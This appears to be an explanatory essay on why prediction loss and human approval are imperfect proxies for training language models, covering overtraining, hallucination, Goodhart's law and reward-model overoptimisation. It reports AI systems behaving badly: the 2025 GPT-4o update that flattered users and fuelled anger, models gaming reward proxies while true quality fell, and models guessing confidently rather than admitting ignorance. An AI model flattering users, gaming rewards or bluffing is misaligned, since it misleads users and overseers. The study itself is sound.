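Flatness also turned out to matter for real models. A base model, which is trained only to predict text, normally goes through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on examples of the behaviour its developers want. For *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in its training. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning to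 follow instructions, the copy from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 per cent lower on a test of instruction-following than the copy from 2.3 trillion. Its scores on reasoning and general-knowledge tests also fell, to about the level of a copy trained on half as much text.

To find out why, the researchers added random noise to the parameters of much smaller models. The same amount did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, so at some point the extra damage outweighs what the model gained from extra training. The researchers did not see the problem in the seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo up to 3 trillion tokens, so it may appear later in larger models or not matter much for them.

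Work in 2026 suggests that developers can reduce this fragility. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace it to the common practice of shrinking the training steps towards the end of pretraining, which also helps lower the final loss. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes a training method that favours flatter models. In one comparison with a standard recipe, the resulting model lost 31 per cent less of its earlier ability when fine-tuned on mathematics. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that changing gradually from ordinary text to instructions also helps. A developer who looks only at the base model's loss would have no reason to try these methods.

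Loss can also mislead when a system makes several attempts at a problem and a checker picks out a correct one, as often happens in coding and mathematics. Suppose each problem has one right answer. Model A gives the right answer a probability of 0.05 on every problem. Model B gives it a probability of almost 1 on nine problems in ten, but 1 in 10^20 on the tenth. The average loss on right answers is 3.0 for A and 4.6 for B. Yet with ten attempts per problem, A solves about 40 per cent and B solves 90. With a hundred, A solves over 99 per cent and B still solves 90.

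*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a measure that accounts for the number of attempts. For N attempts, it is the share of good answers that the model gives less than about 1/N of their probability in the data. In an experiment with small models solving a graph puzzle, this measure predicted success over many attempts better than loss did. Coverage sometimes got worse as training went on, even though the loss kept improving. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, training on next-token prediction improves coverage faster than it improves loss. So next-token prediction may be more useful for training a model than loss is for judging one.

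### When better predictors become less like readers

The chess program Maia became more human-like by learning to predict human moves, so one might expect language models to become more like human readers as they get better at predicting words. Researchers can test this because people spend longer on words that are hard to predict. They measure how well each word's surprisal, which is its contribution to a model's prediction loss, accounts for reading times. For years, the surprisals of better language models fit reading times better.

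With larger models, better next-word prediction stopped meaning a better fit to human reading times. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, compared 17 models from three families, using reading times from 181 people who read stories and 10 who read newspaper editorials. Within each family, the larger models had lower perplexity but fitted the reading times worse. They underestimated reading times most for names, nouns and adjectives, probably because a model trained on vast amounts of text can predict obscure names that readers don't expect.

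*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) offers another explanation. Readers usually spend less than a quarter of a second on a word, so their eyes have to start moving on before they have fully worked out how it fits what came before. Reading speed may therefore depend mostly on simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the previous one. In a family of models trained on 300 billion tokens, the fit to reading times peaked after about 2 billion, roughly when the models' predictions most resembled those simple statistics. This evidence is correlational, so both explanations may be partly right.

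Most users don't care whether the words a chatbot predicts poorly are the same ones that surprise them. But this matters when somebody uses a model as a stand-in for readers, for example to judge how difficult a textbook is. A lower loss means the model better predicts what writers wrote. Writers often know things their readers don't, so a model with a lower loss isn't necessarily a better stand-in for readers.

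### What a low loss is good evidence of

Loss predicts ability best when the models being compared have trained on the same text. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) examined more than 6,000 saved copies of models that differed in size, design and training settings. Models that had trained on the same data and reached a similar loss also had closely matched losses on the correct answers to benchmark questions. This held even for Llama and Mamba, which process text in very different ways. The relationship between the two losses shifted substantially when the researchers changed the training data.

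The result concerns the probability a model assigns to correct answers, which can rise for a long time before the model starts choosing them. On one set of difficult science questions, Mamba's loss fell as the formula predicted, although the model never did better than chance.

This is part of why loss is an unreliable way to forecast particular abilities. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the others it jumped suddenly, got worse, went up and down, or showed no clear trend. The share could well differ elsewhere, since one of the irregular tasks behaved predictably in another study with a different set-up. The text used to measure loss also matters. For a question-answering task, one of two training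 collections looked better when the researchers measured loss on web pages, and the other looked better when they measured it on computer code.

These findings are compatible with those of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, because two models with the same loss may have similar abilities even if nobody can predict those abilities beforehand. In 2026 Lourie, Cho and colleagues still relied on this correspondence to draw conclusions from small models, but only with the training data held fixed. Without that condition, loss can be a poor guide to a model's abilities. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) compared 50 models of the same size that differed in features such as training data and objectives. Perplexity was a misleading predictor of which of two models would do better after fine-tuning, and other measures taken before fine-tuning cut the error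 rate by more than half.

Loss is therefore valid evidence of how well a base model has learned a certain kind of text. Among base models trained on the same data, it is also good evidence of which is more capable overall. It is a much weaker basis for predicting whether the next model will have a particular skill, or for choosing which model to fine-tune and release. Most people use only the fine-tuned version, which developers no longer train to predict ordinary text as well as possible.

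## Why does the best predictor of text not give people what they ask for?

A base model continues a request as it would any other text. The most likely continuation may be a good answer, but it may also be another question, a popular myth or the same sentence over and over. Prediction loss gives little weight to rare words, even when a lot depends on them. A model that predicts well will also guess at facts it had no chance to learn.

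### Continuing a request instead of answering it

OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. It produced three more requests for stories. When they asked what a list in some code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and no answer, though on other attempts it answered about half the time. These are reasonable predictions, because story ideas often come in lists and questions about code often come from quizzes.

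The examples are from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who picked the prompts to illustrate the problem. They call the language modelling objective "misaligned", because predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their remedy, InstructGPT, took GPT-3 through three further stages of training with the help of about 40 contractors:

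1. The contractors wrote good responses to a set of prompts, which came partly from OpenAI's customers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these responses, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to the same prompt, for 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives each response a score.
3. The model responded to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the responses, and training made high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty discouraged the model from moving too far from its stage-one behaviour, and the researchers mixed in some ordinary text prediction to preserve its other abilities.

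The reward model turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(rA − rB)))

This is the Elo formula on a different scale, with one point of reward worth about 174 Elo points. InstructGPT therefore learned from something like a win rate, where people's preferences decided which response won.

Stage one still trains the model to predict text, but the text now consists of examples of what people want. Even so, loss was a poor guide to when to stop training. Loss on responses held back from training rose after one pass through the data, but the researchers made 16 passes because the reward model's scores and people's ratings kept improving. A likely reason is that a prompt has many good responses, and the loss only measures how well the model predicts the one a contractor wrote.

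The contractors preferred responses from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's response 85 per cent of the time. InstructGPT invented information about half as often as GPT-3 (21 per cent against 41 per cent) in tasks such as summarising, where everything should come from the text supplied.

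The contractors had to infer what customers wanted from their prompts, and they agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. But a separate group who had produced no training data had similar preferences, so InstructGPT had not just learned one team's taste. Many of the prompts came from people already using early versions of InstructGPT, which might have favoured the model, but the results were much the same on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3.

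How well training on instructions works depends on the instructions. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78 and 79 per cent of the time. Such collections favour tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and short factual questions. Those tasks made up about 18 per cent of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent.

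### Repeating what people get wrong

People also write false things, and a model that predicts their writing accurately will predict the falsehoods too. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) called these imitative falsehoods. A better predictor should repeat common myths more reliably, even though it should make fewer arithmetic errors, such as GPT-3's answer of 14,812 to 1241 × 123 (the correct answer is 152,643).

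The researchers wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied "You smash a mirror", and the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. The table shows the percentage of answers from each size of GPT-3 that human judges considered true, informative, or both. An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so "no comment" is true but not informative.

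| Parameters | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 |
| 175 billion | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |

The best-known finding was that larger models were less truthful. This was mostly because they gave fewer empty or irrelevant answers, not because they got more of their informative answers wrong. The share of informative answers that were true stayed between 19 and 22 per cent at every size.

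There is still some evidence that size made things worse. Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they couldn't avoid the question. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, which suggests that the myths, not the wording, caused the problem. The scores make GPT-3 look worse than it was, because the researchers had dropped questions that its largest version consistently answered correctly. But they did not filter the questions this way against another family of models, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which showed a similar trend.

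The trend did not last. In 2025, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, a post by the test's makers, reported that the highest scores now often come from the most capable models, and that even base models seem to improve with size. The post leaves open whether this holds when base models write their own answers. Tuned models still score well above base models of similar general ability, so further training seems to help.

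Tuning seems to make models more or less truthful depending on the data and the test. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) tested several models before and after training on human ratings and found that their accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell by 25 per cent on average. Most of the fall came when the models were trained to imitate written responses. But when models wrote their own answers, InstructGPT's were true and informative about twice as often as GPT-3's.

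The test itself has problems. In the original multiple-choice version, several wrong answers were often paraphrases of one another, so a model could do well by picking the odd one out. The makers replaced it with a choice between one true and one false answer. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) then showed that a simple formula could pick the true answer 68.9 per cent of the time without seeing the question. The formula used only six features of the answers, such as their length and the number of negative words. Negative words help because the true answer to a question about a myth is often "no". The paper also cites a small language model that reached 83 per cent from the answers alone, after training on that task.

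*HalluLens* (2025) adds that some of the reference answers are wrong or out of date, and *Safetywashing* (2024) questions whether tests like this measure anything beyond general ability. The test's makers reply that a good score takes both knowledge and a tendency to tell the truth, so if every developer trained that tendency equally well, the remaining differences in scores would mostly reflect knowledge. That is reasonable, but it makes a high score today weak evidence that a model is more truthful than an equally knowledgeable one.

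### One wrong digit in a thousand tokens

Suppose two models predict a 1,000-token page of instructions for a patient, and one token is the digit that gives a drug's dose. Model A gives the right digit a probability of 0.9 and model B gives it 0.1. They predict the other 999 tokens equally well.

The dose adds 0.105 nats to A's total loss and 2.303 to B's (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Averaged over 1,000 tokens, the difference of 2.197 is about 0.0022 nats per token, which raises perplexity by 0.2 per cent, for example from 12.5 to 12.53. If the models write the page by sampling tokens from these probabilities, A gets the dose wrong one time in ten and B nine times in ten.

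B could even have the lower loss. If A gives each of the other tokens a probability of 0.5, B only has to give them 0.5012 to make up for its worse prediction of the dose. The loss on the dose also depends only on the probability of the right digit, so B's score is the same whether the rest of its probability is on a slightly low dose or a fatal one.

A developer could give important tokens more weight. If the dose counted a thousand times as much as other tokens, the gap between the models would be about 1.1 nats, which would be obvious. But somebody would have to decide which tokens matter and by how much, because the text doesn't contain that information. Prediction loss is easy to measure largely because it needs no such judgements.

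The example is a stronger objection to comparing models by their average loss than to training them on it. Training pushes a model towards the right token in proportion to 1 minus that token's current probability, so the push is nine times as strong for B's dose as for A's. Training would therefore push strongly against B's mistake, even though the mistake barely changes the average.

### The most probable text is not the best text

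Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that a model that predicts human writing well does not write well if it always chooses the most probable words. They had GPT-2 continue the openings of web pages using several methods, producing 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each. One method, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token at every step. Another, beam search, keeps several partial continuations and extends the ones with the highest total probability. A third, pure sampling, draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

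The table gives the perplexity GPT-2 assigned to each kind of text, and the percentage of passages that ended in a phrase repeated at least three times.

| Text | Perplexity | Ends in repetition (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 12.4 | 0.3 |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 73.7 |
| Beam search | 1.5 | 28.9 |
| Pure sampling | 22.7 | 0.2 |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.1 | 0.4 |

Given an opening about the discovery of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, beam search soon repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable, so the model can't easily get out of the loop. Human text is clearly less predictable than beam search's output, as measured by perplexity. Holtzman and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid stating the obvious, though that explanation is a conjecture.

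Pure sampling fails because GPT-2 spreads a little probability over tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens, and picking even one can spoil all the text that follows. If these tokens have a combined probability of 1 per cent at each step, the chance of avoiding them all for 200 tokens is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent.

The researchers' solution, nucleus sampling, draws each token from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.95. The set may contain a single token when one word is nearly certain, or hundreds when many words would fit. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later explained why such methods work, proving that discarding tokens below a suitable threshold can guarantee that every remaining token could really occur there.

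Nucleus sampling also came first on a measure that combines the model's probabilities with people's ratings of how typical a text seemed. This shows that its text resembled human writing in quality and variety, which suggests but doesn't prove that people would like to read it. The problem is also smaller in tasks like translation, where the source text limits what the model can write.

These results don't show that GPT-2 was a bad predictor. A perfect predictor would assign the right probability to everything people might write, and sampling from it would produce text just like theirs. The mistake is to treat the most probable text as the best, and the prediction loss doesn't determine how a developer should choose words from the model's probabilities.

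### Why good predictors make things up

In May 2025 researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Plausible falsehoods like these are called hallucinations. Unlike the myths in TruthfulQA, they don't have to appear anywhere in the training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that they would occur even if every sentence in that text were true.

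A page that starts to give someone's birthday nearly always goes on to give a date. A model that has never seen this person's birthday can predict that a date will follow, but not which one. Its loss is lowest if it spreads probability over all 365 days, so any date it writes is almost certainly wrong. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would predict the text badly because such pages rarely say that.

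Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with sorting. Take a collection of statements, half of them valid ones from the training distribution and half errors chosen at random. Use the model to sort them by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. They prove that

rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × (rate of errors in sorting) − V/E − δ

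where V is the number of valid statements. For birthdays V/E is small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the gap between how much probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and how much they have in the training distribution. Training on prediction loss tends to make δ small, because whenever there is a gap, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the loss. So a well-trained base model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones has to produce false ones.

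For facts with no pattern, they also estimate how often a base model will be wrong. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of things seen only once in a sample estimates the chance that the next one will be new. With 100 million training examples, the exact bound subtracts about 2 percentage points plus δ, which leaves roughly 18 per cent.

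The theory uses a simplified notion of truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version by Kalai and Santosh Vempala counts as fact anything the source documents could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 version assumes that all the training text is valid, but real text contains errors, which Kalai and colleagues expect to make hallucination worse.

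"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A system that looked up answers in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Developers could train models to do something similar, so the question is why hallucinations persist after fine-tuning.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that most tests reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one may give partial credit. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know". The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. An answer with a 95 per cent chance of being right then earns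 0.95 − 0.05 × 9, or 0.5 points on average. One with an 80 per cent chance earns −1 on average, so the model should abstain and score 0.

*TruthRL* (2025) gives the remedy some support. It trained models with separate rewards for right answers, wrong answers and admissions of uncertainty, and they had the highest overall accuracy and fewest hallucinations of the methods it compared. This shows that a different reward can help in training, but it is harder to establish that public benchmarks are the main reason developers haven't solved the problem. Kalai and colleagues argue for that claim from incentives and don't test it. Their scheme also has the same limitation as the loss in the drug example, because it penalizes every wrong answer equally. They acknowledge that the ideal penalty might reflect the likely harm, but consider this impractical because harm varies with the question, the use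 and the user.

### Does tuning only direct what prediction has learned?

A defender of prediction can accept all these faults and still argue that prediction supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge, while tuning only directs it. The computing used at each stage fits this view. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion operations a second for a day), and the full InstructGPT procedure added 60, or less than 2 per cent. InstructGPT could also follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, although both were rare in its tuning data, so it must have learned most of what it needed before tuning.

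Exam results support the same conclusion. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model averaged 73.7 per cent on multiple-choice exam questions and the tuned model 74.0. Scores on individual exams changed in both directions. For example, the score on the SAT mathematics test fell from 91.4 to 86.2, while the score on the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination rose from 57.5 to 67.5. OpenAI left out questions that need a written answer, because the tuned model would probably have had an advantage from being better at following instructions. But written answers are much closer to what most people ask a chatbot for.

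The InstructGPT result shows that people's ratings depend heavily on how a model is trained to use what it learned from prediction. People preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which has 175 billion, even when the researchers added examples to GPT-3's prompt to show it how to follow instructions. When the two models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3 was given the examples. The examples didn't change GPT-3's parameters, so part of its disadvantage was that ordinary requests didn't bring out abilities it already had.

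Tuning also did not make the small model as capable as the large one. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could follow written feedback to remove offensive words from a sentence. The largest GPT-3 succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time, against 2.5 per cent for an InstructGPT with about 1.3 billion parameters. Someone who needed this done would have been much better off with the untuned model, provided they knew how to prompt it.

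The word "only" in the defender's reply may also be too strong for newer models. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. R1 therefore gave the answer a user would want, even if it was just using knowledge of spelling it already had from prediction.

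## Why does optimising a better proxy, such as human approval, still go wrong?

Human approval looks like a much better proxy than prediction loss because it comes from the people a chatbot should help, and training on it turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. But a rating measures what someone thinks of a response soon after reading it, not whether the advice turned out well. Developers then train models to raise their ratings, and a measure that worked while people only observed it can fail once they try to raise it, a problem economists encountered half a century ago.

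### A joke about the money supply

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so many adopted a target for the amount of money in the economy. There are several ways to measure this amount, and each country chose the one that had tracked national income, and hence inflation, most steadily.

By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted first-person account, the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that any pattern found in economic data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The remark was offhand and based on a few observations, and he never expected anyone to take it seriously. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern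 later gave it its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The monetary evidence is suggestive at best, because an oil shock and a property boom and bust would have disturbed these relationships anyway. British governments set their targets for broad money, which allows a rough comparison with narrow money. According to *The 1981 Budget*, the link between a narrow measure of money and national income survived the 1970s, but the link between £M3, a broad measure, and inflation did not.

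*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of wedding rings, whose sales in April predict weddings in June and perhaps births a year or so later. A government that wanted fewer births might restrict the sale of rings, but couples would marry and have children without them. The correlation was real, but it depended on couples buying rings before they married, a habit the policy would change.

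### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together:

- **Regressional:** choosing whatever scores highest on a proxy also selects for the proxy's errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
- **Extremal:** a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions breaks down in extreme ones. Wind speed depends on height in one way near the ground and in another way above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.
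- **Causal:** somebody changes the proxy by a route that doesn't affect the target. A teacher who alters pupils' marks hasn't taught them anything.
- **Adversarial:** somebody with different goals exploits the proxy. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that regressional Goodhart doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The objection has some force, because Goodhart described relationships that collapse, whereas random error in a proxy usually just makes the results worse than they look.

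### Picking the best of 1,000

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate responses and wants the one with the most value to the user. The developer sees only a score, which equals value plus an unrelated error. Value and error each follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

If the developer could see value, the best of the 1,000 would have an expected value of about 3.2. Scores are more spread out than values, because their variance is 1 + 1 = 2, which makes their standard deviation 1.41. The highest score therefore averages 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.58. To find out how much of that is value, one can use a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give in a more general form:

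expected value = score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

Here the fraction is a half, so the winner's expected value is about 2.3.

That is almost 1 less than the developer would get by seeing value directly, but better than a random pick, which would average 0. Searching harder would also help, since the highest-scoring of a million candidates would have an expected value of 3.4. So would improving the proxy. Halving the standard deviation of the error would raise the expected value for 1,000 candidates from 2.3 to 2.9. The developer would go wrong mainly by treating the winning score of 4.58 as the candidate's actual value.

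The result is very different if huge errors are more common. With a normal distribution, an error above 10 practically never happens. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an extreme result shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, and the chance of an error above x is 1/(2x²) for x ≥ 1. One candidate in 200 then has an error above 10. The highest score among 1,000 candidates is typically about 27, and nearly all of it is error, because no candidate has a value anywhere near that high. The winner's expected value is about 0.1. With a million candidates, it falls to about 0.004, so searching more makes the choice worse.

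In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general result. If a proxy's error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than value, demanding ever higher scores eventually yields responses with no more than average value. If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, demanding higher scores raises value without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) adds that with some heavy-tailed errors, score and value are negatively correlated among the top scores.

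To find out which case applies to chatbots, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models of the kind that scored InstructGPT's responses. One model's scores on 16,000 chatbot-written passages looked roughly normally distributed. A deliberate search for passages with extreme scores found none high enough to cause the problem. This is only moderately reassuring, because the test measured the spread of the scores, not of the errors in them, and the researchers think that errors in real reward models probably aren't independent of value.

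### What the measure leaves out

A proxy can also go wrong without any random error, by perfectly measuring only some of what people want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analysed this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but all the attributes draw on a limited resource. A machine pursues, as far as it can, an objective that includes only some of these attributes.

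In their example, a system recommends content. People value four things equally: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. All four draw on users' limited attention, which the model represents by capping the sum of the squares of the four amounts at 100. The designers can't easily measure diversity or well-being, so they tell the system to maximise the other two. The table shows one possible path, with invented starting amounts and a minimum of zero for each attribute.

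| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy (revenue + engagement) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Partway | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

As the system optimises the proxy, the proxy keeps rising, but total value rises at first and then falls below where it started. Early on, the system trades diversity and well-being, which are plentiful, for revenue and engagement, which are scarce, and people would approve of that trade. It keeps making the same trade after diversity and well-being have become scarce.

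The harm occurs because revenue and well-being depend on the same limited supply of attention. If attention were unlimited, the system could raise revenue without reducing well-being. Once all the attention is in use, the system can raise revenue only by taking attention from something else. It will give up a lot of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, because its objective doesn't include well-being.

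Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. They also worked out when the total loss can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction has to lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute has to be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns are one way to meet the first condition. The minimum of zero in the table limits the loss, so that system ends up worse than it started, but not disastrously.

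A chatbot trained on ratings fits this model fairly well. Raters can see whether a response is clear, polite and encouraging. They often can't see whether it is true, whether it will help the user make better decisions, or how it will affect someone who isn't in the conversation. Some of these qualities compete. When length is limited, more praise leaves less room for criticism, and a response can't tell a user both that they behaved well and that they should apologise.

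Other qualities don't compete, at least at first. A model that learns to follow instructions can become both clearer and more accurate, just as a business with idle staff can take on new work without neglecting the old. The theorem describes the outcome after the machine has pursued its objective as far as possible, so a developer can't use it to work out how much training is too much.

### How far can training push a reward model?

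Gao and colleagues measured where the turning point comes. Asking people to rate enough responses would have been very expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as the truth. They used this model to choose the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models on most of these comparisons to serve as proxies. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised a language model to score as highly as possible on a proxy while tracking its gold score.

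They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the one with the highest proxy score is selected, as in the example with 1,000 candidates. In reinforcement learning, which OpenAI also used for InstructGPT, training changes the language model itself. They measured how far each method moved the model's behaviour using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of responses before and after optimisation and is 0 if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it equals ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 gives a divergence of 5.9.

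Let d be the square root of the divergence, and set the gold score to 0 before optimisation. The curves that fitted the gold scores best were

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln(d))

where α and β are constants that depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β how strongly it bends back down. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to 0 at d = α/β, twice as far out. With reinforcement learning, it returns to 0 at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000, and it predicted the new results well.

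The proxy score kept rising long after the gold score had started to fall, so a developer watching only the proxy would have seen nothing wrong. Random error alone can't explain the fall, because with well-behaved random error a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. Gao and colleagues mostly blame the extremal mechanism. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to score them higher and continues to do so even when answers become far too long.

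*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how such a flaw can escape notice. A model gives a good response (true acceptability 0.9) 49 per cent of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49 per cent of the time and a bad one (0.4) 2 per cent of the time. The reward correctly ranks the good response above the mediocre one, but an irrelevant feature gives the bad response the highest reward. The reward would look sound in checks on typical output, because the bad response rarely appears. If training fully maximises the reward, the model gives only the bad response, and average acceptability falls from 0.74 to 0.4.

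Better proxies could be optimised further before the gold score fell. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and training on more comparisons led to higher gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Larger language models gained less from the optimisation because they were better to begin with, but their gold scores peaked at about the same divergence.

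Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much the number of comparisons matters. The gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(ln(M), K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the developer allows. The logarithm comes from the same arithmetic as the best-of-1,000 example. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so at best they reveal which of those 2M is the best one, and the expected value of the best of many candidates grows very slowly with their number. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in results. If the divergence isn't the limit, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 25 per cent.

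All these experiments used a model in place of people, so they measure only how well one model imitates another. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out a further problem, that raters' choices may not match what people really want.

### The update that users liked

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to reduce the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

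OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report an experiment isolating the effect of the buttons. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

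The tests before the release didn't prevent it. The model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests it had to pass for release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' reactions and released it, which it later called the wrong decision. Because the model was trained partly on approval and then judged partly by approval, the testing was likely to miss the same flaws as the training.

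### What flattery does to people who like it

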